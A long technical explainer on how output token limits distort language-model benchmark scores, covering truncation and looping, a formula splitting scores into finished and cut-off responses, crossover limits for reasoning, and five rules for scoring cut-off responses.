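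A default limit of 1,024 tokens is enough for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with reasoning off, but it is far too low for many reasoning models. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared Microsoft's Phi-4 with Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length. Phi-4 scored 78.92% with about 380 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.23% with about 6,070 tokens per answer, and 53.48% when limited to 1,024. Phi-4-reasoning did worse on these tasks even when it had enough tokens to finish, but an evaluator who kept the 1,024-token default would have measured a gap of about 25 points instead of 7.

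A low limit can also produce misleading results when software automatically improves an evaluation set-up. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) examined such a search around a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on ageing research. The search started with a small token allowance for reasoning. It found an apparent improvement in asking again with reasoning off whenever a response had used nearly all its tokens, and this improvement held up on new questions. Xu and Chen's audit showed that the starting configuration had produced no readable answer to any of 556 questions, and that the gain came from answers that had been missing before. Switching reasoning off altogether, which the search had never tried, did about as well with less than half the tokens.

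### When a higher limit does not help

A higher token limit helps only if the model uses the extra tokens to reach a correct answer. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a study of memory in language models, tested Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B on one task set with limits of 40 and 256 tokens. At the higher limit, the number of cut-off responses fell from 248 to 60 out of 348, but the number of correct answers stayed at 84. The responses that finished only at the higher limit were wrong or in the wrong format.

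Other responses don't finish at all. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of programming tasks, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. It counted an overflow whenever a response reached the limit while the model was still reasoning, which left no answer to test.

Overflow was generally rare on short, simple functions, although one model, OpenReason-7B, overflowed on 27.7% of them. It was common on competition programming problems, and more than half of the responses overflowed for several pairs of model and benchmark. The length of the required answer was not the main cause. In one benchmark, the model is given a short Python function and an output, and must find an input that produces that output. Three of the models overflowed often on this benchmark, even though the answer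 is only a few tokens long.

Within the Qwen3 family, overflow fell sharply with model size, from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B and again to Qwen3-32B, which almost never overflowed outside the competition problems. The study did not test larger models or models with hidden reasoning, so its rates are a poor guide to current commercial systems.

Twist and colleagues found that 94% of the overflowed responses contained a loop, in which the model repeated a passage until it reached the limit. The share was between 85% and 100% for most models, but 62% for OLMo3-7B. A higher limit would probably have only added more repetitions to most of these responses. The software always picked the highest-scoring token, and Twist and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling could change how often models loop.

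Chen used random sampling with each developer's recommended settings and found far fewer runaway responses than Twist and colleagues did. Only 31 of the 45,000 responses reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. Of those, 25 ended in exact repetition, including four that repeated a single token. Chen also used different models and tasks, so sampling may explain only part of the difference.

Doubling an already high limit may achieve little. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, some with a penalty for long responses. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate response length. Truncation at 32,000 tokens could have lowered the accuracy of the versions with the longest responses, so they repeated the evaluation with a limit of 64,000. The pattern remained and the truncation rates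 barely changed, so most responses longer than 32,000 tokens were also longer than 64,000.

Some models often run out of tokens even at a high limit. In *Autodata* (2026), a study of synthetic training data, Qwen3.5-4B reached a limit of 65,536 tokens on 23.75% of responses in one test set and 17.06% in another. Further training on generated problems reduced these rates to 4.09% and 1.85%. An evaluator therefore couldn't say that the original model had room to finish at any limit up to 65,536 tokens, so its score should be reported with its truncation rate.

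### Telling a loop from unfinished reasoning

Before raising a high limit again, the evaluator should look at how the cut-off responses end. A higher limit may help if the model was still working through new cases or calculations, but is unlikely to help if it was repeating the same passage.

A simple program can find exact repetition. Twist and colleagues wrote one that takes the last 64 characters of the reasoning and searches backwards for the nearest earlier copy. The distance between the two copies is the possible length of one cycle. The program then follows the pattern back until it breaks, and reports a loop only if the repeated part covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. These thresholds prevent it from reporting a loop when a model merely restates an equation.

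Length alone would not have identified the loops, since 99% of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still gave an answer contained none. Longer reasoning is also less likely to be right, but not only because of the limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that responses close to their limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, but also that longer responses were wrong more often even among those that finished. Harder problems probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

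Chen's test works on tokens instead of characters, checking whether the last 4,096 tokens repeat with a cycle of at most 2,048. Chen also measured the share of distinct tokens among those 4,096, which was tiny in all 31 runaway responses, including the six without exact repetition. For the two reasoning models, every response that reached the limit was more repetitive than every response that ended normally. The separation was less clear for Llama-3.3-70B, where five long responses repeated themselves and then stopped on their own. So repetition is strong evidence that a response is stuck, but it doesn't prove that the response would never have ended.

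Neither program catches a model that repeats the same ideas in different words, like the one in the previous section that kept proposing and rejecting the same stadiums, so someone has to read a few of the cut-off responses. If the provider hides the reasoning, the evaluator can only rerun the cut-off questions several times with twice the limit. If most attempts now finish, the old limit was too low. If a question sometimes takes 3,000 tokens and sometimes uses up whatever limit is set, the model is probably getting stuck on some attempts, and a higher limit won't fix that.

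### Asking for brevity and enforcing it

Instructing a model in the prompt to reason briefly is an unreliable way to avoid cut-offs, because models often don't comply. In Verma's test of requested budgets, Qwen3-8B went over a budget of 256 tokens on 82.5% of problems. Average reasoning length still grew with the requested budget. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used 397, 479 and 565 tokens when asked for 256, 512 and 1,024. On these easy problems, accuracy stayed about the same as reasoning length increased.

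Twist and colleagues tested four kinds of added instruction on programming tasks. The best result came from instructing Qwen3-8B to consider a few points, such as inputs and edge cases, instead of working step by step. Its average overflow rate fell from 21.4% to 3.6% with similar accuracy. The same instruction, and another simply to be brief, lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, although that model had rarely overflowed without them. Every instruction made OpenReason-7B overflow more. Two other models still overflowed on more than 34% and 45% of tasks with the instruction that worked best for each.

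Asking models to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens worked no better. The share of responses that exceeded that limit fell from 36% to 22% for OLMo3-7B, and by much less for most of the other models.

Enforcing a limit is more dependable. Twist and colleagues also set reasoning budgets from zero to 28,000 tokens, after which the model had to write its answer within the rest of the 32,000 tokens. With the best setting, CodeReason-7B, a model trained for programming, scored almost 20 points above its normal score, and three other small models also improved. The larger Qwen models matched or slightly exceeded their normal scores. OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning.

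No single setting suited every case. On the competition problems, several models kept improving with more reasoning tokens, while on the short-answer tasks the Qwen models got most of the benefit from the first few thousand. Twist and colleagues picked each model's best setting after seeing the results, so an evaluator choosing one in advance should expect smaller gains.

Enforcement also means that the score describes the model together with the software that interrupts it. This is reasonable to measure if users will have the same software, but the score is not comparable with one from a model that stopped by itself. Enforcement also requires control over how the model generates text. If a commercial model hides its reasoning and offers no strict reasoning budget, the evaluator can only lower the effort setting, and then has to calibrate the limit again.

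## Calculating how much of a low score is due to the limit

An evaluator who has the log of a completed run can use a short calculation to find how much the finished and the cut-off responses each contributed to the score. Nie and colleagues used it to explain why Qwen3-8B did so badly on school mathematics when reasoning within a small token limit.

### Splitting the score in two

Every response either finishes or reaches the limit first. Each of these two groups contributes its share of all responses multiplied by its own accuracy:

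A(b) = F(b) × C(b) + (1 − F(b)) × U(b)

- b is the output limit in tokens.
- A(b) is the accuracy over all responses at that limit.
- F(b) is the share of responses that finish. If L is the length a response would have without a limit, F(b) is the probability that L is at most b.
- 1 − F(b) is the truncation rate.
- C(b) is the accuracy among finished responses.
- U(b) is the accuracy among cut-off responses, meaning the share that the scorer marks correct anyway.

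This decomposition is the law of total probability, so it holds for any model and benchmark. It helps diagnose a low score. For example, two models might both score 57%. One finishes every response and gets 57% right. The other finishes 60% of its responses, gets 95% of those right and scores nothing on the rest. A higher limit might help the second model a great deal, but it can't help the first.

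Nie and colleagues measured each quantity for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, with reasoning on and a limit of 512 tokens. They counted a response as finished if it used less than 95% of the limit. By that rule, 37.4% of responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. The scorer also marked 31.8% of the unfinished responses correct.

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The result equals the measured score, but it had to, because all the numbers come from the same responses.

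About 20 of the 56.9 points came from numbers the scorer extracted from unfinished responses, so U(b) depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. At 256 tokens, finished responses contributed only 1.4 of the 18.0 points.

With reasoning off, the same model scored 93.1% at 512 tokens, 36.2 points higher than with reasoning on. Nie and colleagues divide this gap into two parts. The first is the truncation rate times the difference in accuracy between finished and truncated responses, 0.626 × (99.0 − 31.8) = 42.1 points. The second is the accuracy with reasoning off minus the accuracy of finished responses, 93.1 − 99.0 = −5.9 points. Taken literally, this means the limit lowered the model's score by 42.1 points, and with enough tokens the model would have scored 5.9 points higher with reasoning on than with it off.

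That reading assumes the model would also have got 99.0% of the cut-off problems right. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it finished 92.8% of its responses and scored 93.1% overall. The lower limit therefore lowered its score by at least 36 points, but we can't tell from this run whether an even higher limit would have added the remaining six.

### The crossover limit

The crossover limit is the output limit above which a model scores higher with reasoning on than off. Below it, the model loses more points from unfinished responses than it gains from reasoning.

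The crossover is the limit b at which A(b) equals D, the accuracy with reasoning off. If cut-off responses never score, then F(b) = D / C(b) at the crossover. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, 93.1 / 99.0 is 94%, so the crossover is the limit within which 94% of responses finish. At 2,048 tokens, 92.8% finished, which puts the crossover near that limit. If cut-off responses sometimes score, then F(b) = (D − U(b)) / (C(b) − U(b)). With U(b) at 31.8%, only 91% of responses would need to finish.

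An evaluator can estimate the crossover from a sample of response lengths. Suppose a model answers 50 problems at a generous limit and scores 95% with reasoning on and 80% with it off. The ratio of 80 to 95 is 84%, and 84% of 50 is 42. The evaluator sorts the reasoning responses by length and takes the 42nd shortest. If that response has 3,100 tokens, the crossover is at roughly 3,100.

Some responses may reach even the generous limit, so their full length is unknown. Leaving them out would make the typical response look too short. Nie and colleagues instead used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each of these responses as at least as long as the limit. Medical statisticians use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

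Others had found the same pattern earlier. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), skipping the reasoning generally gave better results below about 3,000 tokens. The exception was the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where reasoning did better even with few tokens when the model had one attempt per problem. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports that with a limit of 16,000 tokens, reasoning brought notable gains only on hard problems. On easy problems, no limit is high enough for reasoning to do better if the model is more accurate with reasoning off than in the reasoning responses it finishes.

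### Harder tasks and larger models

Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on two harder sets. One contains 1,187 questions from five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which test skills such as logic and working with dates. The other is MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems.

| Output limit | BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning off | BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning on | MATH-500, reasoning off | MATH-500, reasoning on |
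|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 66.4% | 45.8% | 40.6% | 6.2% |
| 1,024 | 75.1% | 73.6% | 59.8% | 18.0% |
| 2,048 | 75.1% | 86.0% | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| 4,096 | Not reported | Not reported | 68.6% | 71.0% |

The crossover lies between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens for BIG-Bench Hard and between 2,048 and 4,096 for MATH-500. The MATH-500 estimate is less certain than it looks because the lead at 4,096 tokens is only 2.4 points, and a separate run at 2,048 tokens on another type of GPU scored 44.0% instead of 54.8%. The two upper MATH-500 rows also come from that other type of GPU.

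Results on BIG-Bench Hard differ widely between tasks, which the average does not show. On questions about dates, the score was higher with reasoning on at 1,024 tokens. On a task about tracking objects through a series of swaps, Qwen3-8B scored 88.8% with reasoning off and 0.8% with it on at 256 tokens, and reasoning gave the higher score only at 2,048. On questions about causes, the score with reasoning on was still 3.7 points lower at 2,048.

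Nie and colleagues also conclude that the crossover rises with model size. Their GSM8K results at 512 tokens fit a different explanation better.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B (120 problems) | 98.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.2% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 18.4% |

The large drop is between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are almost the same size but belong to different generations. The newer model reasons for longer, with a median of 993 tokens against 540. Within each generation, the larger model scored slightly higher with reasoning on. The generations also differed at higher limits. Qwen3-32B scored the same with reasoning on as with it off at 2,048 tokens, though on only 40 problems, while Qwen3.5-27B still scored about 10 points lower with reasoning on at 4,096. The crossover will therefore probably move when an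 evaluator replaces a model with its successor, even if the size stays the same.

### Predicting the curve from a small sample

Measuring accuracy at every limit takes a lot of compute, so Nie and colleagues tested whether a small sample could predict it. They drew 20 random samples of 50 GSM8K problems each. The predictions were typically off by about 3.5 points across the limits they tested. That is accurate enough to show whether a planned limit is far too low, but not to tell two similar models apart.

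They also used accuracies measured at one limit to predict the score at another. For BIG-Bench Hard, C(b) and U(b) from the 512-token run predicted the score to within 4.3 points at 1,024 tokens and 0.8 points at 2,048.

The same method failed on MATH-500, underestimating the score by about 12 points. At 1,024 tokens, only one of the 500 responses (0.2%) had finished. It was correct, so C(b) was 100%, while U(b) was 17.8%. At 2,048 tokens, 17.8% of responses had finished. With the accuracies from 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 0.178 × 100% + 0.822 × 17.8% = 32.4%, but the measured score was 44.0%. The accuracy of finished responses had fallen to 78.7%, while that of cut-off responses had about doubled to 36.5%, presumably because more of them had reached an answer before the limit.

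So C(b) and U(b) change with the limit, and a run in which almost nothing finished says very little about higher limits.

### Why finished responses are an easier sample

The accuracy of finished responses probably overestimates the accuracy the model would reach with a higher token limit, for two reasons. First, easy problems need less reasoning, so responses to them are more likely to finish. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that response length rose with difficulty on MATH-500. Second, shorter attempts at the same problem are more likely to finish, and *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found across ten reasoning models that shorter reasoning went with higher accuracy within a single question.

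In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, for example, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) asked Qwen3-8B several times for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. One response gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing small primes when it reached the limit. Nobody can tell from the log whether the third response would have been right or wrong if it had finished.

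Jiang and colleagues treat right, wrong and unfinished as three separate outcomes and estimate how likely each is at every token limit. They tested ten model set-ups on 2,787 competition problems, with ten responses per problem. In every set-up, the rate at which still-running responses finished correctly rose early and then declined. For several models, including both Qwen3 versions, responses that finished late enough were more likely to be wrong than right.

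A direct test is to compare the accuracy of finished responses at one limit with the overall accuracy at a higher limit. The training study *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the figures for this comparison, using Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and 32 responses per problem.

| Benchmark | All responses, 8,192 tokens | Finished responses only, 8,192 tokens | All responses, 16,384 tokens |
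|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81.7% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| MinervaMath | 33.1% | 35.6% | 34.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 73.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.5% | 71.9% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2026 | 31.6% | 83.3% | 57.2% |

Accuracy on finished responses was too high an estimate of the model's accuracy on all five benchmarks. The difference was slight on MATH-500 and MinervaMath, but on AIME 2026 the estimate was 83.3%, 26 points above the 57.2% the model scored with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The 83.3% covers only half of the AIME 2026 problems, because all 32 responses to each of the other 15 reached the lower limit. Some responses were still unfinished at 16,384 tokens, so the model's final accuracy may be higher than 57.2%. But accuracy on finished responses had fallen to 75.9% by then, with only two problems left out.

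Accuracy on finished responses can also underestimate the score a model would get with a higher token limit, so it is not a safe upper bound. For a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained further, 80.6% of finished responses on AIME 2026 were correct with a limit of 8,192 tokens, but the overall score with a limit of 16,384 was 86.3%. This may be because the averaging method gave each problem equal weight, however few of its responses had finished. A problem with one quick wrong answer and 31 unfinished attempts therefore counted as 0%. The researchers call these figures descriptive.

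Rerunning the evaluation at a higher limit gives a more dependable estimate, provided nothing else changes. *CleanScore* (2026) reran Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, on GSM8K after finding that 29.8% of its responses had hit a limit of 320 tokens. At 768 tokens none did, and the score rose from 71.0% to 93.0%. But the rerun also used a new program to extract answers, because the model had used the expected answer phrase in only 8.8% of responses, so the result doesn't show how many of the 22 points came from raising the limit. A sweep like Verma's avoids this problem by changing only the limit.

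### What a separate answering step can recover

Unfinished reasoning may already contain the answer, or most of the work needed to reach it. Nie and colleagues tested how much of the loss they could recover by giving the answer its own tokens, which they call a split budget. Their procedure for MATH-500 had three steps:

1. The model answers with reasoning off and a limit of 512 tokens. If it finishes, the software accepts the answer.
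2. Otherwise, the model reasons for up to 4,096 tokens. If it finishes, the software accepts that answer.
3. Otherwise, the software passes the question and the unfinished reasoning to a new request with reasoning off, which has 256 tokens for the answer.

The first step settled 216 of the 500 problems, and the second settled 127. The model got 51.6% of the remaining 157 right in the third step. Its overall score was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% when reasoning and answer shared a limit of 4,096 tokens.

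That 3-point gain combines the effects of two changes, because the procedure also answers many problems without reasoning. For a fairer comparison, Nie and colleagues tested a version that kept the first step but then let reasoning and answer share a limit. This version scored 71.8%, so separate answering added 2.2 points. With 2,048 tokens for reasoning, where more responses were cut off, separate answering added 12.2 points, raising the score from 55.0% to 67.2%. That was still slightly below the 68.4% the model reached with reasoning off.

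The recoverable loss is the truncation rate times the difference between the accuracy of the separate answers and U(b). In a pilot on the first 200 problems, with 512 tokens for the answer, the limit cut off 32% of the responses. The scorer found the right answer in 37.5% of these, which is U(b), and the separate answers were right for 68.8%. The formula gives 0.32 × 31.3 = 10.0 points, close to the measured gain of 12.0. On all 500 problems, the gain was only 6.4 points, with the same answer allowance and an extra attempt when the first reply was hard to read. The pilot overstated the benefit, partly because its problems were easier.

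The gain was much larger for Qwen3.5-27B, which hit the token limit more often. Over three runs of 200 problems, separate answering raised its average score from 45.0% to 79.5%.

Setting aside tokens for the answer can't make up for reasoning the model didn't get to do. On GSM8K, Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 512 tokens but stopped its reasoning after 256 to leave room for the answer. It scored 56.0%, the same as when reasoning and answer shared all 512 tokens.

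In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured how accuracy grows with the length of unfinished reasoning. They stopped Qwen3-14B at different points on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and took the option the model rated most probable as its answer. If the model had already finished, they kept its own answer. Accuracy was 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, almost the same as the 76.8% with complete reasoning. Using reasoning from a different question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, so the gain came from the content of the reasoning and not just from having more text.

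### Other models and much larger limits

The formula is general, but most of Nie and colleagues' results come from Qwen models on mathematics, with limits of 4,096 tokens or fewer. They also tested a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 28.4% at 1,024 tokens to 49.0% at 4,096. That model had no setting for switching reasoning off, so they couldn't measure a crossover.

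A high truncation rate can lower the score much less when the limit is large. In *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B attempted 100 hard programming problems five times each with a limit of 128,000 tokens. It reached the limit on 150 of the 500 attempts and scored 66.8%. With a limit of 250,000 tokens, 124 attempts still reached the limit and the score rose by only 3.2 points. Many of the cut-off responses already contained a complete solution that the model was rechecking, so U(b) was far from zero. Only 35 of the 500 attempts at the lower limit contained no code.

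Two commercial models in the same test, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, never reached the limit of 128,000 tokens. F(b) was 100% for both, so truncation did not lower their scores of 80.8% and 70.4%.

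## Scoring responses that were cut off

Even a generous limit can leave some responses unfinished, as it did for Qwen3.8-27B on hard programming problems. Evaluators handle these responses in five ways: they count them as wrong, leave them out, rerun them with a higher limit, extract an answer from the partial text, or force the model to answer. The same run can get very different scores depending on the rule, because each rule measures something different.

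### One run under five rules

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems. It finishes 60 and gets 48 of those right, and the token limit cuts off the other 40. These counts determine the score under the first two rules in the table. The other three rules also depend on further steps, and the results shown for those steps are invented.

| Rule | What happens to the 40 cut-off responses | Score |
|---|---|---|
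| Count as wrong | All get zero | 48 of 100, or 48% |
| Leave out | The evaluator drops them | 48 of 60, or 80% |
| Rerun with more room | 30 finish, 18 of them correctly | 66 of 100, or 66% |
| Extract an answer | The scorer finds the right answer in 8 partial texts | 56 of 100, or 56% |
| Force an answer | The model gives the right answer in 16 cases | 64 of 100, or 64% |

If all 100 responses had finished, the score would be between 48% (if every cut-off response were wrong) and 88% (if every one were right). The width of this range always equals the truncation rate. After the rerun in the table, only ten responses are unfinished, and the range narrows to 66–76%.

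These bounds assume that the 60 finished responses would not change under a higher limit. That is reasonable if the model has no information about its limit and the evaluator keeps the finished responses, but not if the prompt mentions the limit or the evaluator regenerates all 100 responses with random sampling. The bounds also apply only to these 100 problems and do not account for the sampling error in a benchmark of that size.

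The 80% would be the true score only if 32 of the 40 cut-off responses had gone on to be correct. Since finished responses tend to come from easier problems, the true score is usually lower.

Sometimes the conclusion is the same whichever rule is used to score cut-off replies. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examined how open-weight models respond to scoring rules that treat wrong answers and abstentions differently. Some replies hit the 256-token limit. The researchers calculated the scores as graded, then with every cut-off reply counted as an abstention, and then with every one counted as wrong. All three scores were below zero for every model version, so their main conclusion held in each case.

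### Counting them as wrong

Under this rule, the score is how often the model gives a right answer within the limit. If a higher limit would not change the finished responses, the score may underestimate but cannot overestimate what the model could do with more tokens. The rule is defensible when the evaluation is meant to measure performance under that limit, for example because a product will use the same one. It also has little effect on the score when very few responses were cut off.

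Cut-offs often cluster on certain problems, and counting them as wrong can then produce a misleading pattern. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, on adding pairs of binary numbers with 8 to 128 digits. It counted responses that used up the token limit as wrong. Between 3% and 25% of responses were cut off, depending on how the numbers were formatted. Most of the cut-offs came at intermediate lengths, so in three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers got longer. Leaving out the cut-off responses would have raised accuracy at some lengths by as much as 58 percentage points.

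A gain of that size implies that the limit cut off at least 58% of the responses at that length. If cut-off responses score zero, leaving them out raises the score from F × C to C, where F is the share of responses that finished and C is their accuracy. The gain is (1 − F) × C, which can't exceed the truncation rate, 1 − F. An evaluator who checked only the overall truncation rate, at most 25%, would have missed that most responses at one length were cut off.

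The choice of rule still did not change the main result. Altabaa and colleagues graded a task as easy for a model if accuracy reached 90% at the largest size, and as hard otherwise. No grade changed when they left out the cut-off responses.

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 8,640 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or choosing an apartment for a group. The model had to decide whether to act, ask a question or propose relaxing a requirement. The researchers tried to recover unfinished responses, but 185 were still cut off. They kept these in the total as unsuccessful deliveries, but did not call them reasoning errors. They also calculated an upper bound by assuming that every missing response was right.

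On the 4,320 tasks used to compare models, GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.5% with its 92 cut-off responses counted as wrong. It would have scored 85.7% with them counted as right, so the scoring rule hardly affects the average. But 77 of the 92 came from the largest tasks, where the model scored 80.8%, compared with 85.5% on medium-sized ones. If those 77 had been right, the score on the largest tasks would have been 86.2%. The data therefore can't show whether the model made worse decisions on large tasks or only ran out of tokens more often.

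Li and colleagues also scored pairs of tasks, counting a pair as right only if both answers were right. If one answer in a pair is wrong, the pair fails even if the other response was cut off and would have been right. For scores like this, the evaluator has to work out the upper bound pair by pair, because adding the truncation rate to the score would give the wrong figure.

### Leaving them out

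Excluding cut-off responses gives the model's accuracy on only the problems it finished. This usually overestimates the model's ability and hides how often a user would get no answer. Excluding them is defensible if the cutoff had nothing to do with the problem, such as when a server failed. Otherwise, evaluators should report this accuracy only alongside the share of responses that finished.

Readers can convert between accuracy over all responses and accuracy on usable answers if they know what share of responses contained a usable answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a small Gemma model scored 35.9% over all responses on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 92.9% of its responses contained a usable answer. Dividing 35.9% by 92.9% gives an accuracy of 38.6% on usable answers.

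The same division is a useful check on claims about why answers are missing. *IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark of science problems, reports that leaving out items with cut-off or otherwise invalid responses raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 37% to 54%, and takes this as confirmation that the invalid responses came mostly from harder problems. But 194 of the 288 items (67.4%) remained, and 37% divided by 0.674 is 55%. If invalid responses had scored zero before, accuracy would have risen by about this much even if they had been spread evenly over easy and hard problems. The researchers may be right about difficulty, but they would need other evidence to show it, such as how other models did on the same items.

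In April 2025, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at high effort, but most responses never arrived. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) attributes most of the missing responses to the models failing to respond or timing out, so an output limit may not have been the cause, but the scoring problem is the same. Responses that arrived early were right more often than later ones, and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones that models had also failed at lower effort. ARC Prize concluded that accuracy on the returned tasks would probably overstate the models' ability. It published the figures for transparency but kept both runs off its leaderboard.

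ARC Prize later published scores for both models at high effort on the same set of tasks, in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. The ranges in the table follow from the April figures.

| Model | Tasks returned in April | Accuracy on those | Possible range over all 100 | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 37 of 100 | 82% | 30% to 93% | 60.8% |
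| o4-mini, high effort | 29 of 100 | 89% | 26% to 97% | 58.7% |

Both later scores are within the range and far below the accuracy on returned tasks. o4-mini was ahead on returned tasks but slightly behind in the later scores. If the tasks returned in April had the same results in the later run, each model solved a little under half of the missing ones.

When ARC Prize tested o3 at medium effort, the model returned answers to 93 of 100 tasks. ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong and published a score of 53%. The score would have been 60% if o3 had answered all seven correctly.

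*Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning in models that process images, scores cut-off responses as unanswered. If cut-offs or related failures affect more than 15% of a model's responses in a setting, the researchers mark the result, exclude it from the ranking and draw no conclusions from it. This rule excluded two small Qwen models in most settings. Such a threshold prevents the worst errors, but 15% is high, because a model just below it could have a true score almost 15 points above the published one.

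### Rerunning them with more room

If the evaluator continues the cut-off responses under a higher limit and changes nothing else, the result is the model's score at that higher limit. This is the best of the five rules for estimating ability, and *What Broke & Why* recommends it whenever the limit has cut off a meaningful share of responses. It takes more compute, and a model stuck in a loop may still not finish.

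The rule can give misleading scores if the evaluator instead generates new responses until one fits the old limit. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024. At a limit of 3,500 tokens, the model needed an average of 655 attempts to produce a response that fitted. Accuracy was higher at tight limits than at loose ones, although more reasoning normally raises accuracy. They suspect that short responces come mostly from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while longer ones often contain mistakes and backtracking. Retrying until a response fits therefore favors lucky attempts, and the score can be too high even as a measure of performance within the limit.

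A rerun can also change the system under test. *Same question, different history* (2026) compared how language models describe historical events and assign credit for them. With a fixed limit, the reasoning model GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases, and MiniMax-M2.7 in about 80%. The researchers switched reasoning off for both models, raised the limit for MiniMax-M2.7 and generated the answers again. The rates rose to about 95% and 99%, respectively. The researchers recorded the change in their published settings, but the models produced the new answers without reasoning and might have given different accounts with it.

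### Extracting an answer from the partial text

When a scoring program extracts answers from cut-off responses, the score counts how often it finds the right answer in whatever the model had written. This score can be too high, because the program may pick a number from the middle of a calculation that happens to match the right answer, or the model may have been about to reject a right answer it had written. It can also be too low, because the model may have effectively solved the problem without writing the answer in a form the program recognises.

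Extracting an answer is also different from searching the text for the correct one. A model that discusses every option in a multiple-choice question has mentioned the correct one, so a search would mark almost every response correct. A search is still useful for diagnosis. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) stopped models at various points in their mathematical reasoning, made them answer, and separately checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the reasoning up to that point. Without this check, the researchers could not have told whether a model had inferred the answer or copied it from its own text.

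Extracting an answer is defensible if the answer has an unmistakable form, such as a marked final result or a complete program, and the same rule applies to every model. *Seeking in Space* allows it only when a model leaves its final message blank but puts a properly formatted reply in the reasoning field. Such a reply is probably complete but in the wrong field. Evaluators can extract answers only from visible text, so the same rule may help open-weight models but not commercial models that hide their reasoning.

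### Forcing an answer

When the software stops a model's reasoning and forces an answer, the score measures how well the model can answer at that point. The score may be lower than if the model had finished reasoning, and higher than it would be for users of a product that doesn't force an answer.

An early form of the method is "budget forcing", which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in *s1* in early 2025. When the reasoning reaches its limit, the software adds the marker that normally ends it, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model then answers. The software can also lengthen the reasoning by suppressing the marker and adding "Wait". Muennighoff and colleagues used forcing even in their ordinary tests, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens, so that a model stuck in a loop could still guess. Forcing made little difference at such a high limit, raising the score by one point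 on GPQA Diamond and 0.4 points on MATH-500 and leaving the AIME score unchanged.

How cut-off responses are handled matters much more at low limits. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) compared two ways of enforcing a token limit on 30 open-weight models. With direct termination, the software stopped the model at the limit and extracted an answer from the text it had produced. With early stopping, the software interrupted the model 25 tokens before the limit, told it that time was up and let it use the remaining tokens to answer.

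Early stopping scored higher than direct termination on both GSM8K and MATH-500 until the limit was high enough for the scores to level off or the curves to cross. Sun and colleagues concluded that direct termination underestimates what models can do within a limit, and used early stopping for the rest of their study. However, the early-stopping prompt also warned the model that it might be interrupted, so the two conditions differed in more than how the response ended.

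Their results also show how much a forced answer depends on the prompt. With 150 tokens per GSM8K problem, Qwen2.5-32B scored 56.3% when Sun and colleagues asked it to work step by step, and 88.8% when they asked for a quick answer first and a check afterwards. With the second prompt, the model had usually given an answer before it was cut off. The prompt made little difference for models distilled from DeepSeek R1, which start by reasoning regardless of the prompt.

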